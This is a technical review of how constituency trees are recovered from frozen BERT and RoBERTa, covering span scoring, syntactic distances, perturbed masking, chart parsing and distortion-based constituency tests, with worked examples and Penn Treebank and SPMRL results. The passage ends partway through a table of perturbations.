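# Extracting constituency trees from frozen masked language models: span scoring and layer choice

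## Phrases, masked language models and how a recovered tree is scored

Constituency parsing identifies which neighbouring words in a sentence form phrases and how smaller phrases nest inside larger ones, and represents the result as a tree. Parsers usually learn to do this from a treebank, a collection of sentences for which linguists have drawn the trees by hand. A masked language model such as BERT is trained without these trees, mainly by predicting hidden words. Since 2020, several research groups have nevertheless recovered partial phrase-structure trees from such models without showing them any trees or changing their weights. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (Li and Lu, 2023) does this by making small changes to a sentence and measuring how far the model's internal vectors move. The resulting trees scored between 46.7 and 49.0 out of 100 on the standard English test, depending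 on the model. A tree drawn without regard to the words already scores about 40, so how good these results are depends on what the score counts.

### Constituents and the tests for them

A constituent is a group of neighbouring words that forms a phrase in the sentence's tree. Li and Lu's example sentence is "they watched a film this afternoon". Its tree splits into "they" and the verb phrase "watched a film this afternoon", which splits into "watched", "a film" and "this afternoon". In brackets, the tree is (they (watched (a film) (this afternoon))). A span is any unbroken run of words, whether or not it forms a phrase. This sentence has 14 spans that are longer than one word and shorter than the whole sentence. Three of them are constituents, and the other 11, such as "watched a" or "film this", are distituents.

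Linguists use several tests to judge whether a span is a constituent. One is substitution. If a single word can replace the span and leave a good sentence, the span is probably a constituent. In "they watched a film this afternoon", replacing "a film" with "it" gives "they watched it this afternoon", which is fine, but replacing "watched a" gives "they it film this afternoon", which is not. A constituent can usually also stand alone as the answer to a question ("What did they watch?" "A film"). It can often move as well, so "this afternoon, they watched a film" is good English, but "film this, they watched a afternoon" is not.

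The tests are rough and sometimes contradict one another. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (Cao, Kitaev and Klein, 2020) gives an example of a false positive. Replacing everything after the first word of "stock prices rose after the announcement" with "it" produces "stock it", a grammatical command, although the replaced words are not a phrase in the original. Cao and colleagues therefore averaged the results of several tests, including coordination (joining the span to a copy of itself with "and") and clefting ("it was the London market that..."), so that one misleading result could not decide the outcome.

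In the example sentence, "did so" can replace "watched a film", since "They did so this afternoon" is also good English. By that test "watched a film" is a constituent, but the tree above contains no such phrase because it places the verb, the object and the time expression side by side. A hand-drawn tree therefore reflects some of its annotators' choices as well as facts about the sentence, and a parser can lose points for a grouping that a linguist might defend.

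Behaviour also provides evidence of constituents. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) describes an experiment in which people and ChatGPT saw one demonstration, where the researchers had deleted a noun phrase from inside a verb phrase, and then had to delete words from a new sentence. Both removed whole constituents more often than expected by chance. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2025, and the abstract quoted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* reports 372 human participants, all native speakers of Chinese or English. The evidence about ChatGPT comes from its outputs, whereas extracting a tree from BERT relies on the model's internal values.

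### What a masked language model computes

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) train a model to recover words or word pieces picked at random from a passage. The training program picks 15% of them, replaces 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random item from the vocabulary, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model usually receives "my dog is" followed by the marker, but sometimes receives "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. In every case it has to assign a high probability to "hairy". Because nothing in the input marks which visible words are genuine, Devlin and colleagues argue, the training forces the model to keep a context-dependent representation of every word, including the visible ones. The model can use the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a GPT-type model uses only those to the left.

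BERT's second training task was to predict whether one passage follows another in the original text. Its training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and masked-word task but changed most of the rest of the training. They dropped the next-passage task, used over 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and chose new masks each time a passage was repeated, whereas BERT's training used each masked version four times. Li and Lu obtained trees of similar quality from both models, so the next-passage task is not necessary for the effect. The training task they share is masked-word prediction, which makes no reference to phrases.

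Both models are stacks of processing steps, or layers, with 12 in the base versions and 24 in the large ones. Each word enters as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base versions and 1,024 in the large. Each layer takes the vectors of all the words and outputs a new vector for each word. A word's vector at a given layer is its hidden representation there. "Film" starts with the same vector in "they watched a film" and "a film of oil", but the layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the two vectors differ by the upper layers.

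Attention heads do the mixing. A base model has 12 in each layer and a large one has 16. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, set out the computation. By three learned linear transformations, a head turns each word's vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. It then computes

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)  and  oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j. The weights that word i gives add up to 1, and the output oᵢ is the weighted average of the value vectors.

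Some heads track particular grammatical relations. In the tenth head of BERT-base's eighth layer, the object of a verb gives its largest weight to that verb in 86.8% of cases, as "film" would to "watched". Always guessing the word two places back is right in 40.0% of cases. No one trained the head to do this. But a link between an object and its verb does not show where a phrase begins or ends. Clark and colleagues also found no single head that covers grammar as a whole. The best one matched 34.5% of all the word-to-word relations in their test data, against 26.3% for always guessing the next word. Much of the weight has nothing to do with grammar, and in layers 6 to 10 more than half of it goes to the marker that separates passages.

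The leaves of a treebank tree are words, but the models split rarer words into pieces, so that "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". Each split word therefore needs a single representation before a tree can be built. In the data of Clark and colleagues, about 8% of words were split. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, represented a split word by the average of its pieces' representations. They also tried using only the first or the last piece, but this did not improve results. Li and Lu also average the pieces.

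### What "frozen" excludes

BERT is usually fine-tuned, which means adding an output layer for a task and then adjusting all the weights on labelled examples. A frozen model keeps the weights it had at the end of its original training. Training-free extraction uses a frozen model and adds no trained component on top. The parser of Cao and colleagues is not training-free, because they fine-tuned RoBERTa on five million sentences to tell real sentences from scrambled ones, although they used no hand-drawn trees for training. In a side experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the model frozen but trained a single linear layer on treebank trees. This is a probe, and its score depends partly on what the added layer has learned.

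Even in the strict setting, where the model never receives a gold tree (a hand-drawn tree that serves as the answer key), the experimenter uses gold trees to decide which layer to read. Li and Lu chose the layer that scored best on a development set, a group of sentences with gold trees set aside for such choices. This is a single setting with 12 or 24 possible values, so the choice can influence the result only slightly. Kim and colleagues had more options, since they also selected the attention head and the formula for comparing two words.

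### The test sentences

The standard English test uses the *Wall Street Journal* portion of the Penn Treebank. By convention, researchers train on sections 2 to 21, choose settings using section 22 and report results on section 23, which has 2,416 sentences. For other languages, Li and Lu ran a multilingual version of BERT on eight treebanks from the SPMRL collection, which was assembled for a 2013 shared task on parsing languages with rich word forms.

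| Language | Development sentences | Test sentences | Average test length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Penn Treebank) | 1,700 | 2,416 | 20 |
| Basque | 948 | 946 | 10 |
| French | 1,235 | 2,540 | 26 |
| German | 5,000 | 4,999 | 16 |
| Hebrew | 500 | 716 | 21 |
| Hungarian | 1,051 | 1,009 | 17 |
| Korean | 2,066 | 2,287 | 11 |
| Polish | 821 | 822 | 8 |
| Swedish | 494 | 666 | 14 |

These methods all produce binary trees, in which every phrase splits into exactly two parts, and the number of possible binary trees grows rapidly with sentence length. An eight-word sentence, the Polish average, has 429 possible trees, while a 20-word sentence, the English average, has about 1.8 billion.

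### Scoring a tree

The usual score is unlabelled sentence-level F1 (S-F1), which compares the spans of the predicted tree with those of the gold tree. A predicted span counts as correct if its first and last words match those of a gold span, whatever kind of phrase it is. Precision is the share of predicted spans that are in the gold tree, and recall is the share of gold spans that are in the predicted tree. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The evaluator computes F1 for each sentence and then averages, so a short sentence counts as much as a long one. Corpus-level F1 pools the spans of all sentences first and generally gives a different result.

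*Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) says that earlier work varied too much on these points for fair comparison, and the conventions it adopted have since become common. The evaluator removes punctuation, since commas and full stops reveal many phrase boundaries. If a phrase contains only another phrase, the evaluator counts the two as one. It also discards trivial spans, meaning single words and the whole sentence, because every tree contains them.

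In the example sentence, the remaining gold spans are "watched a film this afternoon", "a film" and "this afternoon". Any binary tree over six words has four non-trivial spans. A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the first word of what is left, and so on.

| Tree | Non-trivial spans | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | watched a film this afternoon; a film this afternoon; film this afternoon; this afternoon | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
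| Left-branching | they watched a film this; they watched a film; they watched a; they watched | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A best possible binary tree | watched a film this afternoon; watched a film; a film; this afternoon | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

If the trivial spans were counted, 9 of the right-branching tree's 11 spans would be among the 10 gold spans, and the tree's F1 would rise from 0.57 to 0.86.

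The last row of the table shows the limit on a binary tree's score. The gold tree divides the verb phrase into three parts. A binary tree cannot, so it must add a fourth span, either "watched a film" or "a film this afternoon", which the metric counts as wrong. Across the Penn Treebank test set, the best possible binary trees score 84.3 (published scores multiply F1 by 100), so a parser that scores 49 is about 35 points below the highest score it could reach.

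### What a tree scores without looking at the words

On the Penn Treebank, right-branching trees score 39.4 in Kim and colleagues' tests and 39.8 in Li and Lu's. Kim and colleagues got 18.1 for random binary trees and 18.5 for balanced trees, which repeatedly split the sentence in half. Left-branching trees score lowest, at about 9. Kim and colleagues also ran their method on a network of the same general type as BERT but with random weights. It scored about 20, so the architecture without training does barely better than chance.

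English grammar accounts for the high right-branching score. Verbs come before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, so phrases tend to start with a short word and extend to the right. A verb phrase often runs to the end of the sentence, as it does in the example, and the right-branching tree then automatically contains it. In Kim and colleagues' figures, that tree contains 71% of the gold verb phrases but only 24% of the noun phrases, many of which, like "a film", end in the middle of a sentence. The share of gold phrases of one type that a tree contains is called label recall. It can show when a parser's respectable S-F1 comes largely from a preference for right-branching trees, which is one of several ways S-F1 can mislead.

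The advantage does not carry over to every language. On a Chinese treebank, *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* reports 20.0 for right-branching trees and 15.7 for random ones. Li and Lu give no branching scores for the eight SPMRL languages. They instead compare their trees with those of two grammars trained on raw text, arguing that such grammars can subsume the simple baselines. It is therefore unclear how much of each language's score a fixed branching rule would have achieved.

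## Scoring by comparing pairs of words

A right-branching tree scores about 40 without using the words at all. To do better, a parser needs a number, computed from the words, that changes at phrase boundaries. Three methods first published in 2020 get that number from a frozen model by comparing pairs of words. They differ in which pairs they compare and how they turn the comparisons into a tree.

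### Syntactic distance

A syntactic distance is a number assigned to the gap between two adjacent words, so a sentence of n words has n − 1 of them. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) introduced the idea in a language model designed to learn sentence structure. The design relied on earlier evidence that nearby words are enough to identify where a constituent begins or ends.

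Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018) formally defined syntactic distances in *Straight to the Tree*. The gap between two adjacent words has the same height as the smallest phrase that contains both, with single words at height 0. The syntactic distances are any numbers that put the gaps in the same order as these heights. In "they watched a film this afternoon", "a film" and "this afternoon" have height 1, the verb phrase has height 2 and the sentence has height 3, so the five gaps have heights 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 from left to right.

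To turn distances back into a tree, the parser splits the sentence at the largest distance, then does the same inside each part until only single words remain. Here it first splits off "they". The next largest value, 2, occurs twice because the verb phrase has three parts. If the parser takes the leftmost of the two, it splits off "watched" and then separates "a film" from "this afternoon". Only the order of the distances matters, so 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 would give the same tree.

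Shen and colleagues trained a network on treebank trees to predict these distances and phrase labels, and it reached a labeled F1 of 91.8 on the Penn Treebank. A list of distances can therefore hold nearly all of a tree's structure. When a frozen model gives poor trees by this method, the problem is the distances themselves, not the use of distances to represent trees.

Scoring gaps also avoids a flaw in an older parser, which scored each word and split the sentence next to the highest-scoring word. That word stays in one of the two parts, where it still has the highest score, so it also determines the next split. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, proved that some trees are impossible under this rule, including ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). With random scores, the last few words of a sentence were twice as likely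 to form a phrase as the first few, a bias that raises the parser's evaluation score on English. Once a parser splits at a gap, the gap lies in neither part, so its score cannot affect later splits.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* by giving the gap-splitting rule random numbers. Its corpus-level F1 was 18.30 on English and 18.27 on English with the word order reversed. A rule that favoured right-branching trees would have scored higher on ordinary English, where phrases extend to the right.

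### Distances from a frozen model

Kim and colleagues replaced the trained network with a fixed formula:

dᵢ = f(g(wᵢ), g(wᵢ₊₁))

Here g turns a word into a list of numbers taken from the frozen model, and f measures how much two lists differ. The function g can return either the word's hidden representation at some layer or its attention distribution, which is the set of weights from that word to every word in the sentence, taken from one attention head or averaged over all the heads in a layer. Kim and colleagues had noticed in plots of attention weights that groups of neighbouring words with similar weights often matched phrases, such as "when price increases can be sustained" in the ninth layer of BERT-base. The method therefore assumes that words in the same phrase attend to the same parts of the sentence.

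There are five choices for f:

| Distance | Applies to | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | hidden representations r, s | Σₖ abs(rₖ − sₖ) |
| L2 | hidden representations r, s | √( Σₖ (rₖ − sₖ)² ) |
| Cosine | hidden representations r, s | (1 − cos θ) / 2, where θ is the angle between r and s |
| Jensen-Shannon | attention distributions P, Q | √( (KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)) / 2 ), where M = (P + Q) / 2 and KL(A, B) = Σ A(w) log(A(w) / B(w)) |
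| Hellinger | attention distributions P, Q | √( Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² / 2 ) |

(The cosine formula in the paper's appendix is (cos θ + 1) / 2, which grows as two vectors become more alike. It has to be subtracted from 1, as in the table, to work as a distance.)

Suppose that within "watched a film" an attention head gives the following weights, which are invented for illustration:

| | to "watched" | to "a" | to "film" |
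|---|---|---|---|
| from "watched" | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| from "a" | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| from "film" | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

The Hellinger distance is 0.63 between "watched" and "a" and 0.08 between "a" and "film". The larger distance comes after "watched", so splitting there gives the correct tree, (watched (a film)).

Attention distributions gave the best trees for seven of the eight models that Kim and colleagues tested, including all four versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They explain that hidden representations contain much besides phrase structure, and a plain distance between two vectors mixes all of it. Attention also had more chances to score well, because Kim and colleagues kept whichever combination did best on the development set. A base model has 312 combinations of layer, head and distance for attention, but only 36 combinations of layer and distance for hidden representations.

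Their experiment with a probe suggests that hidden representations hold more information about phrases than these distances recover. They replaced f with a linear layer trained on gold trees, and the hidden representations of XLNet-base, a relative of BERT, then gave an S-F1 of up to 65.1, compared with 40.1 for the best training-free setting on that model. Some of the gain came from training the probe, since the same procedure reached 41.2 on a network with random weights. The 24-point difference between the two networks must come from pretraining.

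For BERT-base, the best training-free setting scored 32.4, above random trees (18.1) but below right-branching trees (39.4). The trees it produced contained 63% of adverb phrases, which tend to be short, but only 28% of verb phrases and 28% of subordinate clauses.

The splitting rule helps explain why long phrases are harder to recover. A span in the middle of a sentence appears in the tree only if the gaps at its two ends are both larger than every gap inside it. A two-word phrase has one internal gap and a ten-word phrase has nine, and overestimating a single gap is enough to break the phrase. If the distances were pure noise, a two-word span in the middle of a sentence would appear in the tree one time in three, and a ten-word span one time in 55. Yet for both lengths, the method judges each boundary by comparing the two words on either side of it.

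### Adding a preference for right-branching trees

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when the parser has a built-in preference for the shape of English trees. They increased each distance by an amount that shrinks steadily from the first gap to the last:

d̂ᵢ = dᵢ + λ · AVG(d) · (1 − (i − 1) / (m − 1))

Here m is the number of gaps, AVG(d) is the average distance in the sentence and λ sets how strong the preference is. With λ = 1.5, the value they used, the amount added falls steadily from 1.5 times the average distance at the first gap to zero at the last. Steadily falling distances produce a right-branching tree, so the result approaches the right-branching baseline as λ grows.

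The following invented distances for the example sentence contain one mistake. The gap before "this" is slightly larger than the gap after "they".

| Gap | they / watched | watched / a | a / film | film / this | this / afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Added amount | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| New distance | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

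Without the added amounts, the parser first separates "they watched a film" from "this afternoon". This splits the verb phrase, and no later split can rejoin it, so the F1 is 0.57. With the added amounts, the parser splits off "they", then "watched", and then separates "a film" from "this afternoon". This is one of the best possible binary trees, with an F1 of 0.86. The original distances were in the right order except at the top, where a mistake does the most damage.

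On the Penn Treebank, the adjustment raised BERT-base's score from 32.4 to 42.3, and the other three masked models gained between 8 and 10 points. BERT-base improved mostly on long phrases. Recall rose from 28% to 49% for verb phrases and from 28% to 45% for subordinate clauses, but only from 42% to 46% for noun phrases. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models do not properly capture the right-branching character of English, at least as far as their method can detect.

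The score of 42.3 is only 2.9 points above that of right-branching trees, and part of it comes from a rule that the experimenters supplied, so it should not be taken as a measure of what BERT has learned. In their tests on MNLI, a collection of shorter sentences with machine-made trees, the rule raised BERT-base's score from 36.1 to 52.7, compared with 51.9 for right-branching trees. The two sets of trees had nearly the same recall for subordinate clauses (64% and 65%) and for verb phrases (70% and 75%), which suggests that the adjusted trees were mostly right-branching, with a few corrections.

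### Perturbed masking and the impact matrix

Words that belong together don't have to be similar. "A" and "film" have different roles in a sentence, but if "film" is hidden, "a" is a useful clue that a noun is missing. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures how much each word influences the model's prediction of every other word.

To find the influence of "a" on "film", they first mask "film" and give BERT "they watched a ___ this afternoon". They record the vector at the masked position. Because "film" itself is hidden, this vector can depend only on the other words. They then mask "a" as well, give BERT "they watched ___ ___ this afternoon", and record the vector at the position of "film" again. The impact of "a" on "film" is the distance between the two vectors:

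f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖ H(x without xᵢ)ᵢ − H(x without xᵢ and xⱼ)ᵢ ‖

H(...)ᵢ is the vector at position i, and the double bars stand for Euclidean distance, the L2 distance above. Computing this for every ordered pair of words gives the impact matrix, which has one row and one column per word. The impact of "a" on "film" can differ from the impact of "film" on "a". A 20-word sentence requires 210 different inputs, 20 with one word masked and 190 with two.

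When BERT splits a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues mask all the pieces together and average the impact over them. They also tried measuring impact as the drop in the probability that BERT assigns to the masked word. They compared this with the vector measure by using the matrix to build dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on (as "film" depends on "watched"). On sentences of up to ten words, 52.7% of the links were correct with probabilities and 58.6% with vectors, so they used vectors from then on.

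One of their test sentences contains the phrase "social media transitions on Capitol Hill". Both "media" and "on" are next to "transitions", but "media" is closer to it in the tree. The impact between "media" and "transitions" was also far greater than that between "on" and "transitions". A model with no information about phrases would probably show about equal impact for both pairs.

To build constituency trees, Wu and colleagues wrote a parser called MART (matrix-based top-down parser). For a span from word i to word j, it considers each possible split k, which gives a left part L (words i to k) and a right part R (words k + 1 to j). It then chooses the k with the highest value of

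F(L, L) + F(R, R) − F(L, R) − F(R, L)

F(L, L) is the total impact among the words of the left part, and F(R, R) is the same for the right part. The two subtracted terms are the impacts that cross the split, one for each direction. A good split therefore has high impact within each part and little between them. The parser then splits each part in the same way.

Each total also has to be scaled for the size of its block. For the left part, the formula is

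F(L, L) = Σₐ Σᵦ f(xₐ, xᵦ) / (2(k − i)), with a and b both running from i to k

A word has no impact on itself, so a block of m words has m(m − 1) entries that count. Dividing their sum by 2(m − 1) gives m/2 times their average, rather than the average Wu and colleagues describe, so larger blocks carry more weight. For a single word, the formula divides zero by zero, so a program has to handle that case separately.

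MART uses more evidence per decision than the syntactic-distance method, since every pair of words in the span affects the choice of split. But it is still greedy, because it picks the best split for the current span without checking whether good splits will remain inside the parts, and it never revises earlier splits. With BERT-base it scored 42.1 on the Penn Treebank test set, 2.3 points above right-branching trees. On sentences of up to ten words it scored 58.0, against 56.7 for right-branching trees. Li and Lu ran the same code on BERT-large and the two RoBERTa models and got scores between 41.3 and 42.9.

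Some of that score comes from the shape of the splits. Wu and colleagues describe each split as ((words before k) (k (words after k))), so word k always forms a phrase with everything to its right. Dyer and colleagues found that this shape favours right-branching trees. Wu and colleagues report that they added a right-branching bias on purpose, for a fair comparison with older parsers that had one, and that removing it lowered BERT's score by only 0.9 points.

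The reversed-English test is less favourable to MART. Li and colleagues trained one BERT model on ordinary English and another on the same text with the word order reversed, and ran the released MART code on both. MART's corpus-level F1 was 35.8 on English, the same as right-branching trees score on that test, and 19.5 on reversed English. The gap-splitting method, with its added preference switched off, scored 24.9 on English and 25.2 on reversed English. With random numbers in place of the impacts, MART still scored 26.1 on English and 15.4 on reversed English.

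These results may be consistent with the loss of only 0.9 points. A built-in preference matters most when the scores contain little information, and Li and colleagues trained their models on far less text than the original BERT was trained on. MART with the original BERT finds 45% of noun phrases, whereas right-branching trees contain 25%, so the impact matrix supplies some information about phrases. But an advantage of 2.3 points over a baseline that the parser already favours is weak evidence of how much it supplies.

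Li and Lu suggest that word-to-word impact may be better suited to dependency trees than to constituency trees, because dependency trees consist of links between words. The original results fit this suggestion. The best dependency trees beat a simple baseline, which links each word to its neighbour, by 9.1 points on short sentences and 6.7 on a second test set. The corresponding leads for constituency trees were 1.3 and 2.3 points. The dependency parser was told which word was the root, which may have helped it slightly. However, Buder-Gröndahl, in *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, compared the output of perturbed masking with Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, and found several major differences that have no counterpart in linguistic theory.

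### Scoring a span by all the words in it

A parser can score every span and then look for the tree with the best total, instead of looking for the best place to split. Mareček and Rosa did this with translation models, as *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) describes. They noticed that in some attention heads, runs of neighbouring words attend to the same token. They added up this attention for each run and used the totals to build a tree.

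Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, applied span scoring to BERT and its relatives. They kept the attention distributions and the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances of the syntactic-distance method, but used them to measure how much the words of a span differ from one another. A low score means that the words have similar attention distributions, so the span is more likely to be a constituent. For a span of m words from i to j, their pair score is the average distance over all pairs of words in it:

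s_p(i, j) = (2 / (m(m − 1))) · Σ f(g(wₓ), g(w_y)), summed over all pairs x < y in the span

Their other option, the characteristic score, first averages the attention distributions of all the words in the span to get a single distribution c. It then averages the distance of each word from c:

s_c(i, j) = (1 / m) · Σ f(g(wₓ), c), summed over all words x in the span

For a 20-word span the pair score takes 190 comparisons and the characteristic score takes 20. Neither is consistently more accurate.

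With the invented attention weights for "watched a film", the Hellinger distances are 0.63 between "watched" and "a", 0.08 between "a" and "film", and 0.57 between "watched" and "film". The pair score of the whole span is their average, 0.43. Both possible trees contain the whole span, so they differ only in the smaller phrase, which scores 0.08 if it is "a film" and 0.63 if it is "watched a". The total is 0.51 for (watched (a film)) and 1.06 for ((watched a) film). For longer sentences, Kim, Li and Lee find the tree with the lowest total by chart parsing, an exact search over all binary trees.

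This addresses two weaknesses of syntactic distance. A boundary no longer depends only on the two words beside it, and an unusual pair has less influence when it is averaged with many others. The search also compares complete trees, so a high-scoring first split cannot force bad splits lower in the tree.

The change brought a moderate improvement in English. With a single attention head, RoBERTa-large rose from 33.8 with syntactic distances to 38.6 with span scores, the largest gain among the models tested, though 38.6 is still slightly below the right-branching baseline. Combining the trees from several heads raised the scores further. In other languages, Kim, Li and Lee compared the methods with this combination already in place and with a version of BERT trained for each language:

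| Language | Syntactic distance | Pair score | Characteristic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 41.4 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| German | 38.4 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| Korean | 51.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| Swedish | 35.6 | 38.4 | 38.9 |

Korean is an exception. Syntactic distance also scored higher there with three of the four multilingual models, although in one case by only 0.2 points. Kim, Li and Lee suspect that properties of the language explain this, but they did not investigate. Greedy splitting is therefore not always worse, though it can be badly wrong on a particular sentence.

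Span length also causes a problem for these scores. A binary tree over n words contains n − 1 spans of two or more words, but those spans can be mostly short or mostly long. If nearby words tend to have similar attention distributions, short spans will score well whether or not they are phrases, and the best-scoring tree will tend to contain many of them. English trees, however, contain many long phrases that run to the end of the sentence. Neither formula corrects for this, because dividing by the number of comparisons does not make a typical long span score as well as a typical short one.

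Both scores also assume that all the words in a phrase have similar attention distributions. This is plausible for "a film" but less so for "watched a film this afternoon", where "afternoon" may have little in common with "film". Kim, Li and Lee found that their trees contained more than half of the noun phrases in every language they could check, but were relatively weak on verb phrases, which are generally longer and more complex. Using every word in the span gives the parser more evidence about whether the words in a long phrase are similar, but the parts of a long phrase can belong together without being similar.

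## Scoring a span by disturbing the sentence

Linguists avoid this problem by testing a span as a whole instead of comparing its words with one another. To test whether a span is a constituent, they replace, isolate or move it and judge what happens to the sentence. A program can make the same changes to the input of a frozen model and measure the distortion, which is how far the hidden representations move. If phrases act as units inside the model, a change that keeps them whole should cause less distortion than one that breaks them up.

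### Swapping phrases and swapping other spans

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues tested this prediction on sentences from the Penn Treebank in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021). They swapped two phrases that contained no smaller phrases. Swapping "a film" and "this afternoon" in "they watched a film this afternoon", for example, gives "they watched this afternoon a film". As a control, they swapped two spans of the same lengths that crossed phrase boundaries. Swapping "watched a" and "film this" gives "they film this watched a afternoon". Both swaps move four words, so the number of words moved cannot explain a difference between them.

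To measure distortion at a given layer, they collected the vectors of all the words into one matrix for the original sentence and another for the changed one. They z-scored every dimension, which means subtracting its average over the treebank and dividing by its standard deviation, so that dimensions with large values would not dominate. They then put the changed sentence's vectors back into the original word order, so that "film" lined up with "film", and computed

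distortion = ‖Z − P⁻¹Z̃‖ / √(T·D)

Z and Z̃ are the two z-scored matrices, P⁻¹ undoes the swap, T is the number of words, and D is the number of dimensions in each vector. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A distortion of 0 means that no vector changed. Two unrelated sets of random vectors would have a distortion of about √2 (1.41), so a value near that means the change to the sentence has left almost nothing of the original representation.

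In BERT-base, swapping two phrases caused less distortion than the control swap. The difference also appeared in the vectors of words that neither swap moved, so breaking a phrase affects the representation of the whole sentence.

A second experiment swapped two adjacent words. Swapping "a" and "film" breaks no phrase boundary, while swapping "film" and "this" breaks two, the end of "a film" and the start of "this afternoon". Distortion increased with the number of boundaries broken, and this effect grew from the lower layers to the upper ones.

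Words in the same phrase also tend to occur together more often, and a model could be sensitive to that without representing phrases. Alleman and colleagues therefore estimated how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict, and controlled for this statistically. The table gives the estimated difference in distortion between swaps within a phrase and swaps across a boundary. A negative number means swaps within a phrase cause less distortion.

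| BERT-base layer | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | −0.0021 | −0.0011 |
| 1 | −0.0011 | −0.0005 |
| 2 | −0.0074 | −0.0053 |
| 4 | −0.020 | −0.014 |
| 8 | −0.034 | −0.023 |
| 12 | −0.042 | −0.031 |

From layer 4 upwards, co-occurrence accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the difference. The rest is statistically very clear but small compared with 1.41, the value for an unrelated representation. It is small partly because one swap directly changes only two words, while the metric averages over the whole sentence.

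The adjacent-word result also held in RoBERTa and three other pretrained models. In versions of the models with random weights, distortion was the same at every layer and for every kind of change. Sensitivity to phrase boundaries must therefore come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

Alleman and colleagues also tested whether the distortion reflects a loss of grammatical information. They trained probes on the vectors of normal sentences and applied them to sentences with swapped words. As distortion increased, a probe that identified parts of speech was barely affected, but one that reconstructed distances in the constituency tree did steadily worse. The decline was largest when the swapped words were far apart in the tree.

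They also shuffled whole sentences in blocks of one to seven words. Shuffling single words distorted even the early layers, but shuffling large blocks had little effect until the later ones. The upper layers therefore draw on wider stretches of the sentence, as measuring long phrases would require.

However, strong distortion at a layer does not show that the model processes grammar there. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) measured how far typos and similar noise moved the vectors at each layer of GPT-type models. They then copied the clean vectors into the noisy run, one layer at a time, to see whether the correct answer returned. In the two models where this procedure was reliable, it tended to work worst at the layers whose vectors had moved most, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. Neighbouring layers are so alike that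 each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations, and typos are a different kind of change from a broken phrase. The result is still a reason not to assume that the most distorted layer is the most important one.

### The distortion of a single span

Alleman and colleagues needed the gold tree to decide which words to swap. A parser has to work in the other direction, scoring every span without knowing which ones are phrases. Li and Lu do this by applying the same changes to each span in turn. Their distortion formula is

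d(H, H̃) = ‖H − H̃‖² / T

H contains the original vectors of the words being compared, and H̃ contains their vectors in the changed sentence, both from the same layer. T is the number of words. The squared Frobenius norm sums the squared distances the vectors move, so d is the average squared distance per word. The formula leaves out the z-scoring step, so dimensions with a wide spread of values count for more.

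Squaring the distances makes no difference when a program ranks spans of equal length on a single comparison, because it preserves their order. It matters when several comparisons are added, because one large distance can outweigh several small ones. On the Penn Treebank with BERT-base, the squared version scored 49.0 and the unsquared version 47.6. Both averaged 45.8 across eight other languages, so squaring is not essential.

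Li and Lu use three perturbations, each modelled on a constituency test:

- **Substitution** replaces the span with a single mask marker and measures how far the surrounding words move. If the span is a phrase, one word should be able to take its place without changing the words around it very much.
- **Decontextualization** keeps the span and replaces everything on each side of it with a single mask. It measures how far the words of the span itself move. This corresponds to the question-and-answer test.
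- **Movement** puts the span at the front of the sentence, and in a separate input at the end, with commas between the parts. It measures how far all the words move.

The table applies them to the constituent "a film" and the distituent "watched a". A blank stands for one mask.

| Perturbation | Span | Input to the model | Words compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | a film | they watched ___ this afternoon | they, watched, this, afternoon |
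| Substitution | watched a | they ___ film this afternoon | they, film, this, afternoon |
| Decontextualization | a film | ___ a film ___ | a, film |
| Decontextualization | watched a | ___ watched a ___ | watched, a |
| Movement to the front | a film | a film, they watched, this afternoon | all six |
| Movement to the front | watched a | watched a, they, film this afternoon | all six |
| Movement to the end | a film | they watched, this afternoon, a film | all six |
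| Movement to the end | watched a | they, film this afternoon, watched a | all six |

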